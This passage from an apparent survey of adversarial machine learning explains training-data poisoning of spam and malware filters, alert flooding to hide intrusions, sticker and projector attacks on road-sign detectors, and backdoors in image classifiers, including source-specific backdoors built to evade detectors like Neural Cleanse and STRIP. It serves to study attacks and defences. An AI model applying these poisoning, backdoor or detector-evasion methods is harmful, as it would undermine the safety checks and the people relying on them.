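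SpamBayes learns from messages already labelled as spam or legitimate. Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers that contain the word w. The word's raw spam score is

P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w)).

When the training data contains equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, the score of a word w is the share of messages containing w that are spam. A word found in 2 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones scores 2/12, or about 0.17.

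A word that appears in only a few messages gives weak evidence, so SpamBayes moves its score towards a starting value x:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w)).

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets the weight of the starting value x. If x = 0.5 and s = 1, a word found in only one training message, a spam, scores 0.75 instead of 1.

To score a new message, SpamBayes selects up to 150 words with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the n selected words with a statistical method by Fisher:

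H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ log f(w)),

where χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. S is the same expression with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). H is close to 1 if the words are typical of spam, and S is close to 1 if they are typical of legitimate mail. The message's score is I = (1 + H − S)/2. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if I is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

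The third label, "unsure", makes errors harder to count. Some email programs put unsure messages in a separate folder, where the user may overlook them. Others leave them in the inbox, so spam that the filter was uncertain about ends up there too. Nelson and colleagues consider an unsure label on a legitimate message nearly as bad as a false positive.

### Making the filter useless, or hiding one message

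Most earlier attacks on spam filters altered the spam itself, for example by replacing suspicious words with synonyms or adding common words. Nelson and colleagues instead attacked the training data. Their attacker can choose the text of the emails sent to the victim but has little control over the headers. The filter later trains on these emails as spam, which is the correct label because they are unsolicited.

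In the dictionary attack, each email contains a huge list of ordinary words. Suppose the training data has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the attacker adds 101 of these emails. A word that appeared in 2 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones now appears in 103 spam messages, and its raw score rises from 0.17 to 0.91. A more common word, found in 100 spam messages and 400 legitimate ones, rises only from 0.20 to 0.33. The attack therefore works mainly by raising the scores of less common words.

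In SpamBayes, adding one word to an attack email doesn't change the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. The best attack email would therefore contain every word that might appear in the victim's mail. Nelson and colleagues approximated this email in two ways, with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings.

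With 101 attack emails built from the Usenet list in its training set of 10,000, or 1 per cent, SpamBayes misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate messages. The attack emails were few but very long. At 204 emails, or 2 per cent, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together.

The spammer wants the victim to see advertisements, and making the filter block legitimate mail is only a means to that end. A user who finds a third of his mail missing will switch the filter off or keep searching the spam folder, and either way he will see more spam.

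The focused attack tries to make a spam filter block one particular legitimate message. For example, a company competing for a contract might try to block a rival's bid by sending the customer spam that contains the names of the rival, its products and its employees, so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages with an inbox of 5,000 messages, simulating an attacker who correctly guesses only some of the words in the targeted message.

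| Attack | Attack emails | Share of original mail | What the attacker knows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, Usenet words | 101 | 1% of 10,000 | the language | 36% of legitimate messages misclassified |
| Focused | 100 | 2% of 5,000 | about half the words in the message | the chosen message misclassified 32% of the time |
| Focused | 300 | 6% of 5,000 | about 30% of the words in the message | the classification of the chosen message changed 60% of the time |

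The paper describes the 300 emails as 16 per cent of the original training mail, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6 per cent. A well-informed attacker removed the chosen message from the inbox 90 per cent of the time.

The focused attack needed a larger share of the messages than the dictionary attack, though its emails were much shorter. The competitor needs the rest of the customer's mail to arrive normally. A dictionary attack might also hide the rival's bid, but if a third of the customer's other mail disappeared too, the customer would probably look in the spam folder and find the bid.

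### Defences, and later attacks on training data

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each email before training on it. Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact, trains a small filter on 20 messages, once with the new email and once without it, and compares the results on 50 other messages. It repeats this five times with different samples and discards the email if adding it makes the filter much worse. Each dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. The defence caught every dictionary email in this small test without discarding any of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

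The defence failed against the focused attack. A focused attack email mainly affects one message that hasn't arrived yet, so testing the filter on old mail reveals little damage.

A second defence adjusted the thresholds. The dictionary attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, so a higher threshold may still separate them. With this defence, SpamBayes never labelled legitimate mail as spam. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1 per cent of the inbox, so the filter still lost much of its value.

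The experiment left out people who check the training data themselves. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Van Gasse (2008) wrote that he already did something like the first defence by intuition when he trained the filter by hand. Someone who reads the training mail would easily notice an email containing a whole dictionary, but might mistake a focused email for ordinary spam.

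Later studies of malware detectors show that the share of poisoned data alone doesn't determine the damage. Kozák and Jureček added the altered programs from their evasion experiments to the training data of a decision-tree detector, with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of benign programs. When 10 per cent of the 2,000 training programs were poisoned, the detector caught between 59.6 and 63.8 per cent of malware, compared with 62.4 per cent without poisoning. The weak effect isn't surprising, because the altered programs were made to fool detectors that had already been trained, and in many cases a different detector from this one.

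In a larger training set that combined programs from all the attacks, altered benign programs did more damage than altered malware. Again with 10 per cent poisoned, the detector caught 83.9 per cent of malware when the altered programs were benign and 86.1 per cent when they were malware. The defender can recover some of the lost detections by accepting more false alarms. Raising the false alarm rate from 1 to 2 per cent of benign programs increased detection from 83.9 to 89.4 per cent, but added 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 benign programs.

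Poisoning a much smaller share of the training data can work if the labels are wrong. When Košťál and Jureček added altered malware with false labels, amounting to 0.5 per cent of the training data, the evasion rate rose from 26.1 to 92.8 per cent. This attacker has to get false labels into the training data, whereas the spammer's emails worked with correct ones.

An attacker can also limit poisoning to one malware family. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020), the attacker alters benign training files to resemble the family he wants to protect. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, detection of a family the model had never seen fell to 39 per cent. More poison also rapidly reduced the model's overall accuracy, which could alert the defender.

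Defenders can discard training samples that look very different from the rest. But according to Kozák and Jureček, researchers have since designed poisoning attacks to get around this defence.

### False alarms that hide a real one

A company's security team can read only so many alerts from its detection systems, and an attacker can exploit that limit. Suppose the analysts can read 500 alerts a day and usually receive 300, so they read them all. An attacker then sends harmless traffic that triggers another 2,000. If the analysts pick 500 of the 2,300 alerts at random, the chance that they read a particular genuine one is about 22 per cent.

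The flood is a denial of service, because the analysts can no longer do their job properly. It also helps intruders evade the analysts, who now leave 78 per cent of genuine alerts unread even though the detector correctly labelled the intrusions as malicious. A test that counts only the detector's labels would show no change. Even if an intruder sets off three alerts, there is about a 47 per cent chance that the analysts read none of them (0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78).

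False alerts matter only once the total exceeds what the team can read, so the first 200 extra alerts in this example have no effect. For a genuine alert to have only a 10 per cent chance of being read, the attacker would have to add 4,700 alerts, bringing the total to 5,000.

Analysts rarely pick alerts at random. If they read the most serious alerts first, the attacker's false alerts must look at least as serious as the genuine one to push it out of the first 500. If all 2,000 false alerts come from the same detection rule, the team can switch that rule off and read the remaining alerts, but an intruder whom only that rule would detect can then enter without triggering an alert.

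## Road signs: wrong labels and wrong driving actions

An attacker can change the label a car gives to a road sign without changing what the car does, because the driving system may combine that label with other information, such as the traffic ahead, before the car brakes or speeds up. By contrast, a malware detector's label often determines what happens to a file, because the computer blocks whatever the detector flags.

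### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, assumed an attacker who can't touch the car but can alter the signs it passes. The attacker knows the sign classifier's parameters and wants it to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, so the same alteration has to work in all these views.

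The search looks for the pattern δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), t).

The mask M confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the pattern faint. NPS is the non-printability score from the experiment with printed glasses. J is low when the classifier f gives the target label t. The average is over photographs xᵢ of the sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light. Some were also cropped or brightened by computer. Tᵢ shifts and turns the pattern to fit the sign in each photograph.

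To decide where to put the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues first let the search alter the whole sign, with a penalty that favours a few concentrated changes. They then placed the mask over the areas that had changed most and ran the search again. They shaped some of the stickers like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs.

The researchers attacked two classifiers. LISA-CNN recognises 17 common American signs and was 91 per cent accurate on its test images. GTSRB-CNN recognises German signs, though the researchers had replaced the German stop signs with American ones, and was 95.7 per cent accurate. For the stationary test, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by test, they filmed each sign with a phone from a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame.

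| Alteration | Source → target | Classifier | Stationary: target label | Stationary: any wrong label | Drive-by: target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the sign | Stop → Speed Limit 45 | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | Stop → Speed Limit 45 | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | 73.3% | – |
| Black and white stickers | Stop → Speed Limit 45 | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | Stop → Speed Limit 80 | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 86.7% | 87.5% |
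| Poster that fades the arrow | Right Turn → Stop | LISA-CNN | 73.3% | 100% | – |

The "any wrong label" column comes from counting the labels the paper lists for each position. Each stationary rate is based on only 15 positions, so one photograph changes it by almost 7 percentage points.

The researchers had cropped every image to the sign by hand. When they cropped the images for the black and white stickers more or less at random, the share given the attacker's chosen label fell to 70 per cent on LISA-CNN and 60 per cent on GTSRB-CNN, but 90 and 100 per cent, respectively, still received a wrong label.

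### Labels that change what the car does

That loss may not matter to someone who wants cars to drive through a junction without stopping. Nearly any label except "stop" will do, so the threat is source misclassification, although the experiment measured a source/target pair. The exceptions are labels that lead to similar behaviour. The classifier labelled one photograph of the graffiti stickers "yield", and a car that obeys a yield sign still slows down and gives way.

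*DARTS* (2018), another early paper on altered road signs, tests only attacks that aim at a chosen label, on the grounds that they are more realistic. Testing only these attacks makes more sense for signs other than the stop sign. A car that reads a speed limit of 30 as 70 may crash, while one that reads it as 20 only delays its passengers. In the Right Turn experiment, the classifier labeled three of the four images that missed the target as "added lane", another warning sign that wouldn't make a car stop.

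*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) reports a variety of wrong labels from an experiment that placed an infrared display in front of real signs, 5 to 20 metres from the camera. The stop sign was labelled "no vehicles", "speed limit 30" or "keep right", depending on the model and the distance. The labels for a 30 km/h sign included "speed limit 70", "no passing" and "no vehicles". A car that obeyed "speed limit 70" would accelerate, while one that obeyed "no vehicles" would presumably not enter the road.

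Tests of defences often don't distinguish between wrong labels that lead to different driving actions. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test with two printed bars on a real Speed Limit 35 sign. Four ordinary models classified photographs from four distances and were right in 6 of 16 cases, compared with 12 of 16 for the defended versions. In these results, readings of 25 and 85 count as the same failure. The researchers prepared the bars using other models, so an attacker who knows the defended network might cause more errors.

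With a phantom stop sign on a motorway, by contrast, the target label matters and the source hardly does. An attacker who wants cars to brake needs the label "stop" or something close to it, because a phantom "keep right" would achieve little. There may be no source at all if the pattern is on a bare wall, as with fooling images.

### Signs that vanish and signs that appear

A plain sign classifier assigns a sign label to every image it receives, even if the image contains no sign. A car's camera captures a whole street, so the car needs an object detector, a program that finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each one and labels it. Besides mislabeling an object, a detector can also miss one or report one that isn't there. Attacks that cause it to miss objects are called hiding or disappearance attacks, and those that cause false detections are called appearing or creation attacks.

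For most of 2017, researchers disagreed about whether printed patterns could fool a detector at all. In July, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that existing patterns did not disrupt detection from a moving platform. They suspected that each pattern worked only from a narrow range of distances, so an approaching car would misread the sign briefly and then read it correctly.

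Eykholt and colleagues had addressed this by averaging over many distances and angles when they searched for their sticker designs. But in October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published videos of those stickers. They reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

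Lu and colleagues attributed the difference between classifiers and detectors to cropping. Cutting out the sign and resizing it to 32 × 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle before the image reaches the classifier. A detector places its own box, usually a little off-centre, so the pattern's position within the box varies. They added that a classifier for neatly cropped road signs is only useful as part of a detector, so fooling one is no particular threat. They also said that detectors might still be vulnerable, and by December three of the four had shown that they were. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented patterns, including physical ones, that fooled both detectors, though the changes had to be large.

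In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) then adapted their own attack to YOLO v2. This detector divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. It assigns each box a confidence that the box contains an object and a probability for each of 80 classes. YOLO discards a box if its confidence multiplied by its highest class probability is below a threshold.

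To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to keep the sign below the threshold in all 1,805 boxes, so the search repeatedly finds the box with the highest stop-sign probability and lowers it. Creating a false stop sign takes only one box. The search first raises that box's confidence to 0.2 and then its stop-sign probability above 0.5, so that their product reaches the experiment's threshold of 0.1. Both searches kept moving and turning the pattern within the scene, because early versions had failed as soon as the object changed position.

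For the hiding attack, the researchers filmed an altered stop sign, starting 30 feet away and continuing until the sign left the picture. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign. The attacker knew the parameters of YOLO v2 but did not use Faster R-CNN.

| Alteration | Place | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Poster | Outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
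| Two stickers | Indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Two stickers | Outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

Eykholt and colleagues call this attack untargeted, but it is source misclassification because it concerns only stop signs. The attack also succeeds if the model fails to detect the sign.

For the creation attack, the researchers put stickers on an office wall and a cupboard and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLO v2 falsely detected stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of the frames, depending on the video. The researchers describe these results as preliminary because they spent much less time on this attack, so the lower rates don't show that creation is harder than hiding. They also suggest that such stickers could be used for denial of service.

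A hidden sign and a phantom sign also matter at different distances. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested both attacks on YOLO v3 with a real stop sign and a printed poster. Hiding worked in 89 per cent of frames at 20 to 25 metres but only 70 per cent at 10 to 15 metres, because a nearby sign is clearer to the detector. Hiding the sign at the longer distance may still be enough, since a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake on a dry road and may detect the sign too late. The phantom sign was most reliable close up, with over 98 per cent success at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day, and a car that suddenly detects a stop sign at that distance may brake hard.

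A detector that resists hiding attacks can still be vulnerable to appearing attacks. Zhao and colleagues tested their outdoor videos on Mask R-CNN, a detector they had not used to make the patterns. Hiding succeeded in 9 per cent of frames and appearing in 56.2 per cent. They suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, so it is hard to make it miss a real one but easy to make it detect a false one. Similarly, a spam filter with a low threshold is hard to get spam past, but it is easy to make it block legitimate mail.

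### Four production cars

All these tests used research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference. The cars were 2023 and 2024 models from best-selling US brands. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, including one that could recognise both. The researchers tested only attacks meant to hide a sign, and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

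The researchers couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they prepared their stickers on two public detectors. They used three published attacks, including those of Eykholt and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. They tested each attack with each detector on five combinations of car and sign type, for a total of 30 tests, and ran each test three times. Two of the 30 tests succeeded, both in all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised altered speed limit signs. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks carried over to other models.

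So a published attack can work perfectly on a car that people can buy, but an attacker would need luck to pick the right one. One of the two successful attacks, by Eykholt and colleagues, fooled this car every time, even though it had carried over to another research model in only 18.9 per cent of frames.

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory is part of the explanation. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign, or kept displaying it until they had passed. Ordinary object tracking retains an object for about three seconds at most. These cars seem to store a sign along with its location and delete it only when it no longer applies.

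Such a memory hurts hiding and helps appearing. Suppose the car's approach consists of m stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to notice and remember a sign. If the attack succeeds in stretch j with probability pⱼ, then

hiding succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ,

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ).

If each attack has a 50 per cent chance of working in each of five stretches, the hiding attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time and the appearing attack about 97 per cent. Averaged over frames, both attacks would have scored 50 per cent.

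Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to research detectors whose parameters the attacker knows. The hiding attack of Eykholt and colleagues worked in 56.8 per cent of frames but had a 6.6 per cent chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach. For the hiding attack of Zhao and colleagues, the figures were 87.1 and 45.1 per cent. On six other detectors, the attacks of Zhao and colleagues had a 12.4 per cent chance of hiding a sign and a 64.2 per cent chance of creating one. The formulas treat the stretches as independent, so they underestimate the success of hiding attacks if a pattern that fools the detector in one stretch tends to fool it in the next.

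Memory can't fully explain the cars' results, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the one car on which two of them worked had memory. The test conditions may also have mattered. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to reach the sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour, so the cars had far more chances to detect it than they would in traffic.

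Wang and colleagues did not test phantom signs on the cars, although memory makes that goal easier to achieve. They also did not test attacks that turn one sign into another. Success in those attacks depends on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory. If it does, the attacker has to fool the last reading before the car passes a speed limit sign; otherwise, the attacker has to fool the first reading, which the car makes at a distance. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims to have consistently fooled a commercial car's system under real driving conditions, with perturbations made for speed limit signs. Given the 28 failures in the later test, it would be rash to assume that this result carries over to other cars.

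### From the sign to the driving action

A car may not crash even if it fails to detect a stop sign before passing it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that no detector finds every stop sign and that some junctions have lost theirs, so designers have to make cars that cope with a missing sign anyway. The attacker considered in the paper can change the sign or its surroundings in almost any way, so he could cover the sign with a bag instead of designing a pattern to fool the detector.

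Experiments on complete driving systems support the first point. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70 per cent misdetection could still have no effect once the researchers added tracking, planning and control. Phantom signs can also fail to affect driving. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians wore T-shirts printed with patterns meant to be detected as a stop sign. In several cases the model often reported the pedestrians as stop signs, but the vehicle didn't stop. The paper leaves the reason to future work.

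*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that road signs are a popular example in research, although real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. That is a fair objection to treating altered signs as an everyday danger, but it doesn't apply to vandals or to someone with a grudge against a particular person.

According to *SLAP* (2020), a patch on a stop sign can't single out one victim because it affects every car that passes, and people will soon notice that cars aren't stopping. The paper's attacker instead aims a projector at the sign, which lets him choose the vehicle and leave no trace. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts the pattern on the camera instead of the sign, which requires access to the victim's car.

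Some recent attackers aim for a particular driving action and either use wrong labels to cause it or ignore labels altogether. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker wants the victim's car to arrive at a place he chooses, which could be worth money to a thief. He drives in front of it with a display that shows a series of prepared patterns, watches how the victim's car responds, and obeys the traffic rules so that both cars get through safely. In a simulator, the attack brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. *Beyond Crash* also demonstrates the attack on DonkeyCar, a small model-car platform. The success rate of a single pattern would be a poor measure of this attack, because one failure along the way may be easy to correct.

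A car can take the wrong action after reading a sign correctly. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026) reports on simulated tests of driving models that take into account words visible on the road. A sign with the word "Proceed" sent one model through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. The model read the sign accurately and followed it, so a test that counts wrong labels would have recorded no error. By contrast, the article says that a car facing an obscured stop sign would still sense cross traffic and brake.

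## Poisoned training data: backdoors limited to one source class

The stickers on the stop signs exploited weaknesses that the classifiers already had, but an attacker who can alter the training data can create new ones. He adds a mark, called a trigger, to some of the training images and gives those images the label he wants. The trigger can be as ordinary as a yellow sticky note. The trained model then has a backdoor, meaning it gives the attacker's label to inputs that carry the trigger and handles other inputs normally.

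### One pair of digits, or all ten digits at once

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered customers who pay someone else to train a network or who download a trained one. Such a customer checks the network's accuracy on images the trainer hasn't seen, so a dishonest trainer has to keep that accuracy high.

Their first networks classified MNIST digits. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. In what they call the single target attack, the attacker wants the network to classify triggered images of digit i as digit j. They tested the single pixel on all 90 pairs of i and j. At most 0.09 per cent of triggered images failed to receive the attacker's label, and the error rate on ordinary images exceeded that of an honestly trained network by at most 0.17 percentage points.

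In the 2015 evasion experiment on the same digits, some source/target pairs were much harder than others. The choice of pair hardly matters with a backdoor, because training ties the trigger directly to the label, so the attacker doesn't have to make a 1 resemble a 5.

In the all-to-all attack, the network classifies every digit carrying the trigger as the next digit, so a 3 becomes a 4. This worked on over 99 per cent of triggered images. On digits without the trigger, the network's error rate was 0.48 per cent, compared with 0.50 per cent for a network trained on clean data.

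Today's papers usually speak of "all-to-one" and "all-to-all" backdoors, as *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) does, and *DeBackdoor* (2025) adds "one-to-one". For inputs that carry the trigger, the sets of winning outputs are:

| Backdoor | W(s) | Winning pairs among ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | only t, if s = a; otherwise empty | 1 |
| All-to-one | only t, for every s other than t; empty for t itself | 9 |
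| All-to-all | only s + 1, for every s (0 for 9) | 10 |
| Random target | every label except s, for every s | 90 |

The all-to-all backdoor matches none of the four goals defined at the start, because every source class has its own target. The random-target backdoor is untargeted. Gu and colleagues built one into a network that sorts American road signs into stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs, and the network labelled only 1.3 per cent of triggered signs correctly.

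They also built one-to-one backdoors for the same task, with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger. The backdoored networks labelled 90 to 94 per cent of triggered stop signs as speed limit signs. To test the attack outside the dataset, the researchers stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the stop sign as a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

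### Keeping the trigger to one class

The error rates for the 90 digit pairs cover only triggered images of the source digit, so they don't show whether the same bright pixel also makes the classifier label other digits as the target.

A backdoor trained on mislabelled images from one source class probably affects other classes too, judging by *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019). They poisoned a classifier for 43 classes of German road signs with mislabelled images from a single source class, which made up 0.5 per cent of the training data. The trigger then sent 99.6 per cent of signs from that class to the target label, but also 54.6 per cent of signs across all classes. It worked on 98.7 per cent of random pictures that belonged to no class. The network had learned to treat the trigger as evidence of the target class, almost regardless of what else was in the picture.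 When the mislabelled images came from ten classes, the share across all classes rose to 95.8 per cent.

This spillover can expose the attacker. Tang and colleagues give the example of a crooked system administrator who wants a face-recognition system to identify him as the company's CEO. If his trigger is a pair of glasses that works for everyone, a colleague who buys the same glasses will also be identified as the CEO, which may raise suspicion. He therefore needs the system to keep identifying his colleagues correctly even when they wear the glasses, so an empty W(s) for them is not enough.

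A backdoor that works only on inputs from one source class is called source-specific, and one that works on any input is called source-agnostic. Tang and colleagues created a source-specific backdoor by adding triggered images from other classes, with their correct labels, to the training data. The trigger alone no longer predicts the target class, so the network has to learn the combination of the trigger and the source class. With about 3 per cent of the training data altered, the trigger worked on 98.0 per cent of images from the source class, while the network misclassified 4.7 per cent of triggered images from other classes. Accuracy on ordinary signs was 96.5 per cent, about the same as with the source-agnostic backdoors.

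The idea is slightly older than this experiment. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) traces it to the paper on Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector, which warned that a "partial" backdoor limited to some source labels would be harder to detect.

The measured success rate of such a backdoor depends on which images the tester adds the trigger to. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, defines the attack success rate as the number of times the backdoor activates divided by the number of triggered inputs. Suppose a backdoor in a ten-class classifier works on every image from one source class and on no others. Its success rate is 100 per cent if the tester triggers only images from that class, but about 11 per cent if the tester triggers equal numbers of images from all nine non-target classes. A defender who saw only the second figure could wrongly conclude that the attack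 had failed.

### Why detectors missed these backdoors

Many early detectors assumed that a trigger dominates the network's response to an image. Tang and colleagues tested four of them.

For each label, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that sends images of every class to that label, and flags the label as suspicious if the pattern is unusually small. No small pattern does this for a source-specific backdoor, because the trigger fails on most classes. SentiNet cuts out the part of an image that seems to determine its label and pastes it onto other images to see if their labels change too. STRIP blends the suspect image with others and checks whether the label stays the same. A source-specific trigger can fail in both tests, because pasting separates it from the source class it needs and blending obscures that class. Activation Clustering divides the images in each class into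 two groups according to the network's internal features. It works if triggered images form their own group, but with a source-specific backdoor they mix with the ordinary images of the target class.

The table shows the percentage of false alarms when each detector's threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of attacks. The last two rows are for SCAn, Tang and colleagues' own detector.

| Detector | German signs: any source | German signs: one source | CIFAR-10: any source | CIFAR-10: one source |
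|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4 | 95.3 | 5.4 | 92.5 |
| Activation Clustering | 0 | 77.5 | 0 | 21.1 |
| SentiNet | 0.1 | 82.6 | 0 | 85.9 |
| STRIP | 1.8 | 75.4 | 0 | 21.6 |
| SCAn, checking whole classes | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| SCAn, checking single images | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

At its usual threshold, Neural Cleanse flagged 6.5 per cent of the labels targeted by a source-specific backdoor and 5.4 per cent of those that were not, so its warnings barely helped to identify the targeted labels.

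STRIP did better on CIFAR-10 than on the road signs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes instead of 43, so the images STRIP blends are more likely to include some from the source class, which the trigger needs to work. But even when Tang and colleagues ran STRIP with the source class known, it still wrongly flagged 54.2 per cent of ordinary road signs.

SCAn compares the classes with one another. It takes the list of numbers r that the network computes for an image just before its last layer, and splits it into two parts:

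r = μ + ε.

The first part, μ, is the same for all images in a class, such as one person's face. The second, ε, is the variation within the class, such as pose or lighting. Tang and colleagues assume that this variation follows the same distribution in every class, which lets SCAn estimate it from a small set of clean images. In a poisoned training set, the images with the target label come from two classes, so a model with two values of μ fits them much better than a model with one. SCAn flags a class if the improvement in fit is far larger than in other classes.

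SCAn needs attack images to analyse, and when it checks images one at a time, it needs about 50 triggered ones before it becomes reliable. It also began to miss infected classes when an attacker used eight or more triggers with different targets, unless the defender had more clean data. Its central assumption is plausible for faces and road signs, where different classes vary in similar ways. The assumption is less obviously true of a dataset like CIFAR-10, which mixes frogs and trucks, although SCAn worked well there too.

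### Recent detectors

Source-specific backdoors are still hard for newer methods to detect. *SCR* (2026) compares detectors that search CIFAR-10 training data for poisoned images, and includes the attack by Tang and colleagues. With 2 per cent of the data poisoned, seven earlier detectors caught between 46.5 and 98.2 per cent of the poisoned images. With 0.5 per cent poisoned, CT and SPECTRE still caught 95.2 and 85.2 per cent, but the other five caught less than 18 per cent, and two of those five caught none. The paper's own method caught nearly all the poisoned images at both levels, and wrongly flagged 5.9 per cent of clean images at the higher level and 1.0 per cent at the lower. The comparison gives no figures for SCAn against this attack. New methods usually do well in the papers that introduce them, so others need to confirm these results, preferably against an attacker who knows how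 the method works.

Some detection papers don't cover source-specific backdoors. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) defines a backdoored model as one that gives the target label to any input with the trigger. A detector can pass every test under that definition without being tested on a source-specific backdoor.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tested SmoothInv, a method that tries to reconstruct the trigger, using only images from the source class. The paper notes that a real defender doesn't know which class that is, or even whether the backdoor is limited to one class, and would have to test every combination of source and target or run the method on the entire test set, which takes much more computation.

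### Relabelling one class

Poisoning can also make a model misclassify a whole class without a trigger. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) studies this in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and a central server averages the results. The server never sees the data, so it can't check the labels. In the experiments, the CIFAR-10 training images were divided among 50 participants, five of whom took part in each round. The malicious participants relabelled all their images of one class as another, for example dogs as cats, which makes this a source/target attack.

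When 40 per cent of the participants were malicious, the final model labelled no dogs correctly, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 per cent.

The mistakes a classifier ordinarily makes are a poor guide to which pair of classes an attacker will find easiest. The unpoisoned model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 airplanes for birds, yet turning airplanes into birds was a more effective attack than turning dogs into cats in most of the settings.

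Models recovered when the attackers stopped poisoning after 75 of the 200 rounds. Malicious participants in the last round had a much larger effect on the final model, which recognised 57.5 per cent of dogs if at least one of them took part in that round and 73.1 per cent if none did.

Tolpegin and colleagues propose that the server examine the part of each participant's update that affects the output for the suspected source class. In their plots, malicious updates form a visibly separate group, though they report no detection rate. If the server doesn't know the source class, it has to repeat the analysis for every class.

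### How overall accuracy hides the loss

Overall accuracy is a weighted average,

A = Σ w(s)·r(s),

where w(s) is the share of test images in class s, and r(s), called the recall, is the share of those images that the model labels correctly. If only one class changes, overall accuracy changes by that class's loss multiplied by its share. Suppose a model is 90 per cent accurate on each of ten equally large classes, and poisoning halves its accuracy on one of them. That class falls by 45 percentage points, but the average falls by a tenth of that, from 90 to 85.5 per cent. With 1,000 classes, the average would fall by less than 0.05 points.

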